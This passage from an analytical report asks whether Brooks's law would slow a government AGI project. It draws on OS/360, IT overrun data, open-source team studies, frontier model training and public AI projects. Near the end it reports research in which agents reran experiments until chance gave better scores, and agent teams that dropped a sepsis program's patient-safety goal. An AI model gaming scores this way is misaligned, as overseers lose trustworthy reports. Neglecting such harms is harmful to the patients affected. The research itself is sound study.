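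Data centres also differ from tunnels in that companies build many of them, often to similar designs, and can learn from each one. But the famous examples, such as Colossus, were probably built faster than average, because people write about exceptional projects. A site of seven or more gigawatts would also be new. The Dutch project with the worst overrun, at 164%, was the country's first bored tunnel. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) likewise lists a higher range for non-standard civil engineering (6–66%) than for standard work (3–44%). A European laboratory with five ordinary campuses would be closer to standard work than Berg and Ho's single giant site.

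Delay might do more damage than rising construction costs because chips, unlike a tunnel, become less useful if they are put into service late. If the European laboratory's chips arrived on time but sat idle for a year without electricity, they would lose a sixth to a quarter of their useful life, worth €3–4.5 billion, while competitors bought better ones.

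## What goes wrong when a single software project becomes very large?

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of both IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, OS/360, tried to explain in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why the software gave IBM so much more trouble than the hardware. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate, though it eventually became reliable and widely used. A government with a huge AI budget would be tempted to hire a great many people, as IBM did.

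### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admits that this is an outrageous oversimplification, but he gives three reasons for it.

The first problem is that some tasks cannot be divided among people. Much of testing is like this, because programmers often have to fix one fault before they can find the next. Brooks set aside a third of a schedule for planning, half for testing and only a sixth for writing code, which is the easiest part to divide.

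Newcomers also need training, which takes experienced people away from their own work. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager hires two more people to finish in the two months left. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month to do seven person-months of work. They also have to divide the work again, into five parts instead of three, and test it for longer. Brooks estimates that they will finish about when the original three would have, a month late. The two extra people therefore make little difference to the finish date, and hiring delays the project only when the manager does it again.

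Even without a crisis, a project can absorb only so many newcomers at a time. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories estimated that a large project can grow by 30% a year without strain, according to the notes to Brooks's book reproduced in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*. At that rate, a laboratory that began with 100 people would need 13 years to reach the 3,000 that the Centre for Future Generations wants for Europe. This is only one manager's rule of thumb, but even a project that doubled every year would need almost five years.

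Brooks's last reason is communication. If everyone on a project of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. The table shows how much time this takes if each pair needs ten minutes a week.

| People | Pairs | Hours a week each person spends coordinating | Pairs in a hierarchy with groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.5 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166.5 | 4,995 |

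A week has 168 hours, so 1,000 people could not work this way even if they never slept.

### What a hierarchy saves and what it costs

The last column shows the usual solution. Suppose a manager puts 1,000 people into 100 teams of ten, the team leaders into ten groups of ten, and the heads of those groups into one group at the top. That makes 4,500 pairs inside the teams, 450 among the leaders and 45 at the top. The total is 4,995 pairs, or 1% of the original number.

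This works only if people in different teams rarely need each other. Managers therefore define the interfaces, which specify exactly what each part of the system will receive from the others and deliver to them. A team can then write its part without knowing how other teams wrote theirs.

The main drawback is that somebody has to define the interfaces before anyone has written the parts, and may leave out something important. On OS/360, managers limited how much main memory each part could use but forgot to limit how often it fetched data from disk. Programmers who ran out of memory broke their programs into pieces and left some of them on disk. They met their memory targets, but fetching the pieces was so slow that in the first simulation one of the system's compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, compiled only five statements a minute. Brooks thought that many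 of the staff saw themselves as contestants trying to please management, and that few thought about the customer.

A hierarchy is also slow. A question from one programmer to another elsewhere in the organisation may have to pass through four managers. Brooks calls this tree structure a "barely passable approximation" to the way people on a project need to communicate, which is why large organisations also form committees and task forces.

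OS/360's managers tried to solve this by giving every programmer all the project's documents. Within six months each set was about five feet thick, and programmers were receiving about 150 pages of changes a day. The computer scientist David Parnas argued instead that programmers work best when they cannot see the inside of parts written by others. Brooks replied that relying on perfect interfaces was "a recipe for disaster", but he conceded in the book's 1995 edition that Parnas had been right.

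### Who decides on the design?

Brooks thought that the design of a system should come from one person, or from very few people who agree. He learned this from what he calls a multimillion-dollar mistake. The manager of OS/360's design group had ten good people and said they could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise be idle, and promised to do it on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who also finished three months late, and he estimates that the inconsistencies in their work added a year to debugging.

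However, a small team would take too long to build something like OS/360 alone. Brooks estimates that ten programmers would need ten years, even if they were seven times as productive as mediocre ones and gained another factor of seven from needing less communication. His solution is to have a few architects decide what users will see and let the other programmers work out how to provide it. He also liked Harlan Mills's proposal for teams of ten, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the code and the other nine support him. A project with 200 people would then have to coordinate only 20 minds. But Brooks could report only one small trial of this proposal.

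A few years earlier, in 1968, Melvin Conway had argued in the trade magazine Datamation that any organisation that designs a system will copy its own communication structure in the design. Brooks named this Conway's law. If four teams write a compiler, for example, it will probably have four stages. The Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because Conway had not proved his thesis. *How do committees invent?* (2022), a summary of the paper, quotes his point that every way of organising a team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together have no way to do so. Whoever draws the organisation chart therefore makes some design decisions, perhaps without noticing. If several governments divided an AI project by nationality, the software might end up with joins along national lines, much as ITER's vacuum vessel did.

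In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili used Microsoft's records on Windows Vista to test whether organisation affects quality. Several thousand engineers wrote Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 separate program files. For each file, the researchers measured such things as how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left and how many parts of the company they came from. They used eight such measures to predict which files would fail most in the six months after release. Of the files they marked as failure-prone, 86% were, and they identified 84% of all the failure-prone files. The best alternative method, which used the amount of change in the code, scored 79% and 80%.

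This supports Brooks's claim that organisation matters for quality, though the comparison slightly overstates the case for it. One of the eight measures is how often people edited the file, which measures change in the code, and the rival method used it too. The study also doesn't establish the cause, because the most difficult files may attract the most engineers and would fail often under any organisation. Nor did it test whether Vista's structure copied Microsoft's, so Conway's law remains unproven, though it is useful as a warning.

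### How badly do IT projects overrun?

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that the average cost overrun is a poor guide for information technology projects. It is more informative for roads and railways. They collected data on 5,392 projects completed by companies and US government agencies between 2002 and 2014, including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a small number of projects far exceeded their estimates. The worst overrun was on a small project estimated at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000.

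Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (about one in ten) cost more than double their estimates. Beyond that point the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The fitted share of these projects that cost more than x times the estimate is (x/2)^−1.3, so about 40% of them should cost more than four times the estimate, and 12% more than ten times. Adding 50% to the budget would therefore be enough for most projects but far too little for those in the tail.

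Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that interdependence is the cause, because trouble in one component spreads to the others that rely on it. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one goes over budget and the problem spreads to those connected to it. The total costs again followed a power law. But they had designed the simulated system to include one component with 75 connections and another with 25, and they did not test the explanation on real projects.

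The study's data give surprisingly little support to the idea that size itself is the problem. The tails looked much the same across three groups of projects sorted by estimated cost. However, half the projects had estimates below about $700,000 and the largest was under $600 million, so the data provide little evidence about projects that cost billions. The study also leaves out cancelled projects, which were probably among the worst.

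Staff account for a seventh of the Centre for Future Generations' budget, so tripling their planned cost would raise the total by less than a third. Late software would be a bigger problem, because the chips would age unused, just as they would without electricity.

### Do people in larger teams get less done?

Brooks cites an early comparison of nine large systems by Joel Aron of IBM, who found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when the parts interacted very little and 1,500 when they interacted a lot. Bell Laboratories had similar figures, and Brooks wondered whether complicated programs needed more people or having more people made the work slower.

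Later researchers have studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, because these keep a public record of every change. They disagree on whether output per person rises or falls as teams grow. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) examined 164 projects and found that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied output by 2.5. One of its explanations is that a few exceptional people do much of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues then studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that output per person fell as teams grew. They attributed this partly to the growing work of coordination, according to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019).

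Both groups suspected the disagreement came from the choice of projects, since most of Sornette's were small. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each method to both sets of projects. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team.

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
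| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method affected the results much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each group's method. Sornette's group seems to have dropped results that were not statistically significant, which removed many of the cases where extra people made little difference. Scholtes's group counted code that a few founders had written earlier and uploaded when the project began, which made small teams look more productive than they were. Correcting for both biases reduced the difference between the two groups' results but did not eliminate it.

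Sornette's method has another weakness as a guide to hiring. It compares the number of people active in a five-day period with the work done in the same five days, and an approaching release probably raises both. The finding may only reflect these busy periods, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a manager doubled the staff.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful study so far, and it comes from Scholtes's side. It covers 201 projects, chosen to span the whole range of team sizes, with over 100,000 developers. Other things being equal, doubling a team reduced output per person by 22–30%. People also produced less when more of their work was changing other people's code, which fits the case for keeping parts separate.

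If output per person falls by 22–30% when a team doubles, the team still produces 40–56% more in total. If the same rate held from ten people to 1,000, a hundred times as many people would produce between 9 and 19 times as much. That is expensive, but a government in a hurry might accept it. All these studies measure progress crudely, by counting changes to code, and none of them tests what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. They support the weaker claim that large teams are inefficient. Brooks's law still rests mostly on his own experience and arithmetic.

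### Three government failures

In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration hired IBM to build the Advanced Automation System, which would replace the computers and screens used by the country's air-traffic controllers. The agency wanted the system to be out of service for no more than three seconds a year, and it kept changing its other requirements while IBM was writing the software. The estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion to about $7.6 billion. In 1994 the agency cancelled much of the programme and saved what it could for smaller projects.

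The FBI began its **Virtual Case File** in 2001 to replace a system that still depended on paper. The requirements ran to more than 800 pages, the FBI asked for hundreds of changes, and it went through several chief information officers. It abandoned the project in 2005, after spending about $170 million. The replacement, Sentinel, was also running late by 2010, when the FBI took over the work from its main contractor, cut the staff sharply and began to deliver the software in short steps. Sentinel went into full service in 2012. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing the reverse of Brooks's law, that removing people from a late project speeds it up, although the smaller team did inherit some working software.

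**England's National Programme for IT** began in 2002, partly to give every NHS patient an electronic record. The government divided the country into five regions and signed contracts with four main suppliers before most hospitals had agreed on what they needed. Two of the suppliers left, and in 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. A parliamentary committee later put the cost at nearly £10 billion. The programme's national network and digital X-ray system did work, probably because hospitals wanted much the same thing from them, whereas each hospital handled patient records in its own way.

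The main problem in each of these cases was less the number of programmers than that the customer had not decided what it wanted, or had decided without involving the people who would use the system.

### Three large projects that worked

**The Linux kernel**, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers and phones, has tens of millions of lines of code. A new version appears every nine or ten weeks, with contributions from around 2,000 people. They send their changes to maintainers, who are each responsible for one area. The maintainers pass on what they accept to Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991 and still makes the final decision. Most of the code is drivers for particular devices, so someone who works on a network card does not need to know much about graphics.

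Linux developers may change the kernel's internal interfaces if they also repair all the code that depends on them, but they must not break the programs that people run on top of the kernel. This avoids freezing the interfaces too early, but it works only because all the code is in one place and everyone can see it. Unlike most government projects, Linux can also leave an unfinished feature for the next version, so the project as a whole can hardly be late.

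**Apollo's onboard software** did have a deadline. By 1966 the programs that MIT was writing for the spacecraft's computer were behind schedule and too big for its permanent memory, which held about 37,000 words. NASA put Bill Tindall, an engineer, in charge of fixing this, and he and MIT's managers cut features until the programs fitted. MIT also took on more people, which Brooks would later advise against, and had about 350 working on the software in 1968. The programs were ready for the Moon flights. But the fire of January 1967 had delayed the first crewed flight by about 20 months, which gave the programmers the extra time that Brooks thinks late projects need most. The job was also much smaller than OS/360, taking about 1,400 person-years, less than a third as many.

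**The software of the collider experiments** comes from thousands of physicists, many of whom are not professional programmers. At ATLAS and CMS, a small core team maintains a framework, and physicists write modules that plug into it. Each module reads data about a collision from a common store and puts its results back there, so its author seldom has to deal with other modules' authors. Each collision can also be analysed separately, which lets the experiments spread the computing over about 170 centres worldwide. ROOT, the program that most particle physicists use to store and analyse their data, began in 1995 with two people at CERN, while the laboratory officially backed a plan based on commercial software. Physicists preferred ROOT, and CERN eventually adopted it.

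In all three projects a small group could turn down other people's work or ideas. Linux and the collider software also had a large surface area, in Levin and Maas's sense, because devices are naturally separate from one another, and so are collisions. Apollo's programs lacked this advantage because they shared one tiny memory, so its managers had to keep the software small. Each project also had some slack. Linux's developers could postpone features, Apollo's managers could drop them, and the physicists had years to prepare while engineers built the collider.

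The power to refuse would probably be the hardest of these for a government to copy. Torvalds can reject a company's code and the company can do little about it, but the director of a public project who rejects a request from the ministry that funds it may soon lose their job.

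## Is building a frontier AI model that kind of software project?

The core program of a language model is tiny compared with an operating system. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published one called nanoGPT, with about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for training it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A company that trains a frontier model needs much more code to prepare the data, divide the computation among tens of thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail. But most of its money goes on chips and electricity, so a government could spend a great deal without hiring as many programmers as IBM did for OS/360. Whether Brooks's law would still cause trouble depends on how many of the staff have to agree on details with one another.

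### How the work divides

Pretraining is the long computation that produces a base model, and post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards.

| Part of the work | What people do | How far teams can work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, buy and filter text, images and code, and create new examples | Very far, because each source can have its own team |
| Chips and networking | Build data centres, connect the chips and replace faulty ones | Far, once engineers have settled the overall layout |
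| Pretraining | Try out designs in small runs, then train the base model in one large run | Far in the small runs, hardly at all in the large one |
| Post-training | Teach the model to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse some requests | Partly, because every skill ends up in the same weights |
| Evaluation | Test what the model can do and how it might cause harm | Very far |
| Security | Protect the weights, the methods and the buildings | Partly, because one gap can expose everything |
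| Products | Build applications and run the model for customers | Very far, once the model exists |

Much of this work has a large surface area, but everything before the large pretraining run feeds into it, and that run has to work as a whole. Each chip processes a share of the data, then the chips combine their results and all update the same weights before continuing. One failed chip can therefore stop thousands of others. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required substantial work by engineers.

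Faults that do not stop the run are harder to deal with. While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, its engineers investigated several seemingly separate problems that all turned out to come from one bug in a standard function for adding up numbers. The bug appeared only rarely, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how it caused errors that nobody noticed at first and that took much work to trace. Brooks thought managers could not divide this kind of task, and extra engineers would not necessarily have found the bug sooner, since several people were already investigating it without knowing it was the same bug.

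Specialists also have to design the large run together. Weights & Biases recounts that OpenAI's researchers chose the model's shape and training settings jointly with the engineers who ran the machines, because a design that looked good in a small test might run badly on the full cluster. A project could not easily fix the interface between these two groups in advance and let them work separately.

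Post-training is easier to divide, but teams can still undo each other's work. A team that makes the model more cautious may also make it worse at answering harmless medical questions. DeepSeek partly avoided this problem with its V3.2 model in 2025 by training a separate specialist model for each of several fields, then training one general model on their answers. Someone still had to decide how many of each specialist's answers to include.

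### How many people does it take?

Developers often publish a list of contributors with a new model.

| Model | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | About 280 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | About 3,300 |

These numbers are not really comparable. Meta included anyone who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration, and DeepSeek included data annotators and business staff. Google's list is so long that most of the people on it can't have worked closely together. OpenAI's list is more informative because it divides people by task, with separate groups for data, hardware faults, the software that spreads training over many chips, and "training run babysitting".

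DeepSeek is the best evidence that a small organisation can come close to the frontier. Its whole staff was probably not much larger than its list of authors, and its V3 model was competitive with leading American models of the time. But V3's final pretraining run used only 2,048 chips for less than two months. Grok 4's run, a few months later, was about 150 times larger, so DeepSeek does not show that 200 people could manage a run of that size.

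In a recorded conversation in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-4.5 with three of the people who had trained it. Training the model had taken about two years and hundreds of people (*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, 2025). Altman asked how small a team could now remake GPT-4, and Alex Paino, who had led much of the work on GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people.

Those five to ten people would have OpenAI's software, data and experience, which a new government laboratory would lack. Even so, repeating an achievement seems to take far fewer people than achieving it the first time. Daniel Selsam, another of the researchers, thought just knowing something was possible helped enormously. A government that wanted to match last year's models might therefore manage with a small team, particularly if it hired people who had built them.

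Getting ahead can require new software. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said in a conversation about the training run that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. The new run needed more chips than OpenAI had in one cluster, so the engineers had to spread it over several. Using more chips also led to more kinds of failure. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the conversation, OpenAI had to choose between delaying the start to solve known problems and solving them during the run.

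GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment after all this work. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input text as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for its output text. Within two months of the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. An AGI project could likewise complete an enormous training run on time and find that the model was not worth what it cost to use.

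### Is compute the real constraint?

People who think compute matters most can point to how little code a model needs and how quickly a small team can reproduce earlier work. On this view, Brooks's law mostly doesn't apply, because the budget would buy chips rather than add staff who have to coordinate with one another.

There is much truth in this, but when compute is scarce, hiring can slow research down even if the newcomers need no training. Suppose a laboratory reserves 20,000 chips for experiments. With 200 researchers, that is 100 chips each. With 2,000, it is only ten each, and many of their ideas will need more than that for a convincing test. The laboratory then has to decide whose experiments go ahead, with ten times as many people wanting a say.

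OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 fits the opposing view, that coordination gets harder with each generation. But it is one company's description of one model, and part of the difficulty came from moving to several clusters for the first time. OpenAI's engineers could presumably reuse much of the software for this. Each large jump in scale probably needs a period of close cooperation among a few hundred people, after which the work becomes routine. A project like Berg and Ho's, with a final run 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would need several such periods in a row.

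Company heads seem to worry about this too. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman argues for small teams with a lot of responsibility and warns against "40 people in every meeting".

### What happened when companies merged their laboratories?

Until 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which trained separate language models. Google merged them into Google DeepMind that April, after OpenAI's ChatGPT took the company by surprise. The combined laboratory announced its first joint model, Gemini, in December and released the largest version two months later. So the merger did not prevent Google from producing a competitive model fairly quickly.

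Google's later record is uneven. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each took first place on release in the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By the summer of 2026, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15. Gemini 4 followed in October. Google DeepMind was a single laboratory throughout, so the merger cannot be the main explanation for these swings.

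Centralising also made it easier for one priority to displace the others. Turing Post, a newsletter, describes a conflict between DeepMind's scientific ambitions and Google's wish to compete in AI agents. Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to a team working on coding, and within months he left for Anthropic. Turing Post also cites a Financial Times report that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved most of its original members to Gemini, and that nearly a quarter of the original members had left the company. Latent.Space, another newsletter, reports that four of Google's most senior engineers and researchers, including Jeff Dean, left together in 2026 to found a company that automates research. People also leave competing laboratories, and these four may have left even without centralisation.

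Meta's reorganisation was more abrupt. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division combined Meta's AI teams, and Meta offered some outside researchers very large pay packages to join. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs, but none in the small group building its next frontier models. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision, which is very close to Brooks's argument.

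Meta's results improved, and according to Latent.Space it launched a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. But Meta had changed its leaders, many of its researchers, its budget and the size of its teams within about six months, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped. Google's case is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because its spending was rising and it was under pressure from OpenAI.

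Google and Meta also already owned the teams they merged and employed everyone involved, and each had a chief executive who could order the merger. A government that wanted to combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would face three sets of shareholders, incompatible software and staff who had chosen one employer over another. The Google and Meta cases are therefore evidence that centralising need not make a project fail, but they provide very little evidence about how a forced merger of rivals would go.

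### Can AI agents do the work instead?

Brooks wrote about human programmers. AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, avoid some of the delays he described. A laboratory can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute, and each copy can read documentation in moments that took OS/360's programmers days. Adding copies still does not speed up a task that cannot be divided.

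Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into this limit in early 2026 when he set 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler, the kind of program that OS/360's teams had struggled with. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a note in a shared folder. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single task. The agents all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files in each attempt, so that different agents hit different bugs. After two weeks and about $20,000 in computing charges, he had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor.

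Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a larger group of agents that January. At first it treated them all as equals, and 20 of them did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, and hundreds of them wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Outside programmers complained that the published code did not compile at first. Agents have improved a lot since then, but Cursor's solution was the same kind of hierarchy that people use.

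AI laboratories already rely heavily on agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. If labour were the only constraint, OpenAI's research would now go almost seven times faster than with human labour alone. If half of the time went on training runs and other steps that agents cannot shorten, it would go only about 1.7 times faster.

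Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). By then, agents controlled part of the compute used to develop the next models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in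 recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

Both statements may be true. AI could do a large share of the work while the work gets harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The pace may also have risen since Google wrote its October report. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because its findings were part of a formal safety assessment while Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about successful products, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

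Agents have more trouble with original research than with programming. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new post-training method. The researchers compared the results with a human-made method published too recently for either model to have learned about it. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gains, adjusted for the extra time its approach took, and Fable achieved none. Both also repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, so people had to check everything. The test covers a single invention, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But in a large project, unreliable reports from thousands of agents would give the human staff a lot to check.

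Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a much more optimistic possibility, that AI systems might find better training methods and model designs that work on existing chips. Progress would then not have to wait for new chip factories, and a project with many chips could pull ahead quickly with a small human staff. The results from Google and from Owen and Bye suggest that this had not happened by October 2026.

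### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Teams of agents can also neglect problems that a single agent would fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders who dealt only with the manager. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating enough of the sick patients in the test would raise the average to at least $1,445. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models to see which goal the agents would give up.

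Better models do not reliably make better teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five and one with the two weaker models. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

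Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete sepsis program less often, noticed the harm less often and, when they did notice it, were less likely to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the recommender job, however, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A separate AI model labelled the behaviours. It knew how each run had ended, which could have biased it, but it had to support each label with a quotation.

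Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the whole system's safety requirements and let one coder change any file to meet them. OS/360 had a similar problem when its programmers met their own memory targets but made the whole system unbearably slow. An AGI project that used agents to write its training software or safety tests would need a person or an AI responsible for checking the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues studied small teams with deliberately conflicting goals, so we can infer little about ordinary programming from the size of the gaps they measured.

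### How far does Brooks's objection apply?

Brooks's objection applies strongly to the core of an AGI project but only weakly to the rest. Teams that collect data, test models or build applications could grow quickly without delaying one another much, but the group that designs and supervises the largest training runs could not. If that group had 300 people and each needed to talk to every other for ten minutes a week, each person would spend about 50 hours a week in these conversations. Even this group would therefore need a hierarchy, and someone who could refuse changes to the main run.

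Late changes would be especially harmful. When the Federal Aviation Administration changed its requirements for air-traffic software, IBM could rewrite the affected parts. But if a ministry asked for a different mixture of languages in the pretraining data halfway through a 100-day run, the engineers might have to start again or accept a model trained on the old mixture for 50 days. A government would have to settle such questions before the run began and not interfere during it.

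A new laboratory would also do better to start with people who have already trained frontier models together than to recruit thousands of capable people who have never worked together. DeepSeek built a competitive model with about 200 people, and agents now do much of the programming, so the project may never need the 3,000 that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. It would still need an initial team of about 200 experienced people, most of whom already work for companies that pay them extremely well.

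## What have today's publicly funded AI projects achieved?

No government has assembled a team like that to build AGI. Existing public AI projects are smaller and mostly have other goals, but they are the best recent evidence of how governments fund and oversee this kind of work.

| | Who pays | How much | Who decides | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience (2021–22) | French research agencies | Computing time worth about €3 million | Volunteers in working groups | BLOOM, an open language model |
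| OpenEuroLLM (from 2025) | The EU and the members | €37.4 million over three years | A consortium of 20 organisations | Open models for European languages |
| European Future AI Initiative (from 2026) | Seven states and private partners | More than €1 billion | The founding states and their partners | A research laboratory |
| EU gigafactories (from 2025) | The EU, member states and companies | €10 billion of public money, €20 billion hoped for from companies | Private groups that win EU contracts | Data centres |
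| Genesis Mission (from 2025) | The US government, with companies | About $320 million in its first investments | The Department of Energy | AI tools for science |
| South Korea's model contest (from 2025) | The government | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) | The science ministry | Competing language models |

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a research workshop that ran for about a year from May 2021. Its organisers modelled it on the collaborations at CERN's collider, in which scientists stay with their own employers but share one machine. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models, coordinated the work. More than 1,000 researchers from some 60 countries took part, mostly as volunteers, and split into about 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law. French research agencies gave the project computing time on Jean Zay, a public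 supercomputer near Paris.

They produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its main training run used 384 chips from March to July 2022, and anyone could then download the model. The working groups suited jobs that many people could do at once, such as collecting text in dozens of languages, but the training run depended on a small group of full-time Hugging Face staff, with help from specialists at Nvidia and Microsoft.

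BLOOM's volunteer developers found that in English it did about as well as the original GPT-3, then two years old, and worse than several newer company models. Training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM, the largest language model that any company had publicly described by then, took about six times as much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after BLOOM's release, using roughly 50 times BLOOM's compute. It kept GPT-4 private until the following March, so BLOOM's developers were much further behind than they could have known at the time.

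The BigScience team was also unlucky in its timing. A few weeks after training began, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. DeepMind's rule of thumb was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight, and BLOOM had about two. By that rule, the same computation would have produced a better model with 57 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. The team could only extend the run slightly, by repeating some of the text. A company could have started again with a better design, but BigScience had a fixed grant and was about to end.

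BigScience copied the way physicists work together. It differed most from CERN in lacking the treaty, permanent staff and yearly budget that let CERN recover from mistakes. It still achieved a lot for €3 million of computing time, and it is the clearest case of a large international group training a model close in size to the biggest published ones.

### OpenEuroLLM and other European models

OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, spreads its €37.4 million budget thinly across 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads the project, which aims to build open models that cover all the EU's official languages and several others. The EU pays €20.6 million of the budget, and the members also use public supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations budgeted €500,000 a year for each employee of its laboratory. At that rate, OpenEuroLLM's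 whole budget would pay for about 25 people for three years.

In 2025 the consortium and a related project released small models in 38 languages, each with about two billion weights. These are useful for comparing the quality of training data, but they are far behind the frontier. Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that such a sprawling consortium could be as focused as a small company. She has a commercial interest in that argument, but a Swiss project offers some support for it. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, and released it in September 2025. Training it took about 16 times as much compute as training BLOOM.

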